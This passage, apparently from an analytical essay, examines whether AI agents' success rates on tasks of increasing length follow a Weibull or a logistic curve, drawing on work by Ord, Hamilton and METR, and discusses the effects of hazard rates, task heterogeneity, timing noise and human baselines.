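Ord had already noticed that people do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. A κ of 0.37 predicts 22%.

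Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a reply dated 4 February 2026. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Hamilton and Ord both suggest that people may be better at recovering from their mistakes. Hamilton describes a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes and then rarely fails. But the fits use only each task's length and whether the attempt succeeded, not when the attempt went wrong, so a failure rate that falls "as the task goes on" is inferred by comparing short tasks with long ones.

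### The two curves tie

Ord's change of mind doesn't affect the question of skew, because κ changes the slope of the negative log-log curve but not its asymmetry. The test for skew is whether the Weibull or the logistic fits the data better. Both have two parameters per agent, so neither has an advantage in flexibility.

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which, like the AIC, penalises misfit and extra parameters. The Weibull scored better for seven language models and the logistic for the other seven. In a hierarchical version, which fits all fourteen language models together, the logistic scored slightly better.

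METR ran a similar test in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For each agent, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted several curves to the rest and predicted the omitted results. The Weibull did about as well as most of the logistic fits. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents gave the best predictions. METR didn't test a Weibull with one κ shared by all agents, which would be the natural comparison.

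The two curves fit the data equally well because they agree wherever data are plentiful. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours under the Weibull and 12 under the logistic, and 80% horizons of 68 and 70 minutes.

The Weibull and logistic curves diverge in the tails. Hamilton reports that the two horizons are about equal for success rates between 20% and 80%, but that at very high reliability the Weibull horizon is a tenth of the logistic one or less. Ord puts it at a twentieth for 99% reliability. The size of the gap depends on κ and on how the two curves are matched. With κ = 0.6 and a logistic curve of the same height and slope at the 50% point, the Weibull horizon is shorter by a factor of 4.6 at 99% and 13 at 99.9%. All of these high-reliability figures are extrapolations. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing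 the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. That seems right, because curves that are indistinguishable in the centre can differ by almost any amount in the tails.

The trend in horizons is no help in choosing between the curves either. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* points out that dividing the failure rate by some factor multiplies the horizon at every success rate by that factor. But with a fixed-slope logistic curve, horizons at every success rate also grow by the same factor.

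### Why more data on easy tasks may not be enough

Results on very easy tasks could in principle distinguish between the curves. But METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks. Hamilton estimates that a decisive test could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Another problem at the easy end is that agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so they make the fitted slope shallower. METR showed the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A symmetric curve has one slope parameter for short and long tasks, so a few failures on one-minute tasks raise the estimated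 success rate on half-day tasks.

A positively skewed curve fits these failures better than an ordinary logistic curve does, because it nears its ceiling slowly. A logistic curve with a ceiling below 100% also fits them better. METR tried one with a ceiling of 99.5%, and it predicted about as well as the Weibull. So even if the Weibull had clearly predicted best, the reason might have been a few broken tasks, much as wrong answer keys can make a curve look skewed.

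Hard tasks avoid this problem, but they must be far longer than the agent's horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a task eight times as long would take a person 96 hours, and the January suite has no task over 30 hours. Weaker agents are more useful here because their horizons are shorter. METR puts the horizon of an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. On a four-hour task, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives it a 0.02% chance of success, and the matched logistic curve gives it 2.9%. Hamilton cautions, however, that the estimates for weak models rest on limited data.

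### Length is only a proxy for difficulty

The test assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* checks this on the 228 tasks with 26 AIs by fitting a relation that can be nonlinear. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

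A flat stretch like this can look like skew. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an agent with a 30-minute horizon, so its success rate climbs slowly as tasks get shorter and drops quickly as they get longer, which looks like positive skew. For an agent with a 2-minute horizon, the flat stretch covers longer tasks instead, which looks like negative skew. This could partly explain Hamilton's even split between the two curves, though nobody seems to have checked.

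Allowing the bend while keeping the curve logistic improved predictions of held-out tasks on all 12 measures in the paper. Most of the gain was for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the fitted curves nearly coincided for the strongest agents. A better difficulty scale has therefore helped more so far than a different curve shape.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's curve averages over these tasks, which could explain a κ below 1 even if the failure rate stays constant during each task, as Ord noted in his first essay.

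For example, suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is 20 minutes on half the tasks and three hours on the other half. It would complete 46% of one-hour tasks and 7.9% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 46% at one hour would give only 0.2% at eight. A Weibull curve through the two success rates would have κ = 0.57, close to the values Hamilton found.

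Errors in the task lengths also lower κ, because mixing up short and long tasks flattens the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. To correct for these errors, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction raises the κ implied by the horizons from about 0.50 to about 0.66, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

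Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, tries to account for differences between tasks directly. He starts from a product of steps, as Ord does, and ends with a model in which

ln(−ln P) = agent effect + α × ln(length) + task effect

Without the last term, this is the Weibull curve with α in place of κ. METR's logistic fit left errors that were correlated between groups of models, and Ududec's model removed this pattern. Ududec added the task effects at the same time as the skewed curve, so the task effects may have been what removed it. A similar pattern of correlations between tasks remained.

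### Agents' curves and items' curves

An item characteristic curve shows how the probability of success on one task varies with the respondent's ability, while METR's curves show how one agent's probability of success varies with task length. If every agent has the same slope, one curve is the other reversed, and skew found in one would apply to the other. METR found that a shared slope predicts best, which gives some support to the assumption of equal slopes among AI models.

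If slopes differ between respondents, their curves cross. In the table for one-hour horizons, people do better than agents on eight-hour tasks and worse on one-minute tasks. A single ability then can't describe both people and agents, and no single curve for a task covers every respondent.

Even with a shared slope, the comparison treats all tasks of the same length as the same item. To test individual tasks for skew, an analyst would have to estimate each task's difficulty and slope from the agents' results and then compare curve shapes. METR lists task-specific slopes among the reasonable changes it hasn't made.

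### Whose κ is 0.37?

The gap between people and agents is Hamilton's most interesting result and also the one most sensitive to how METR collected its data. Each agent has its own curve, whereas the human curve pools many people. As Ord pointed out, mixing people with different failure rates makes success fall more slowly with task length, just as mixing tasks does. Both kinds of mixing therefore affect the human κ, while only the mixing of tasks affects the agents' κ. Fitting a separate curve to each person would remove this difference, if each had attempted enough tasks.

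The people are also far from a random sample. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities, and they have less background knowledge of a task than someone who does it as part of their job. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which leaves out failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

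ErnestScribbler raises another possibility, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and the available data can't rule it out. If they did, human success would hold up on long tasks partly because better people were doing them, and the estimated κ would be too low for any one person.
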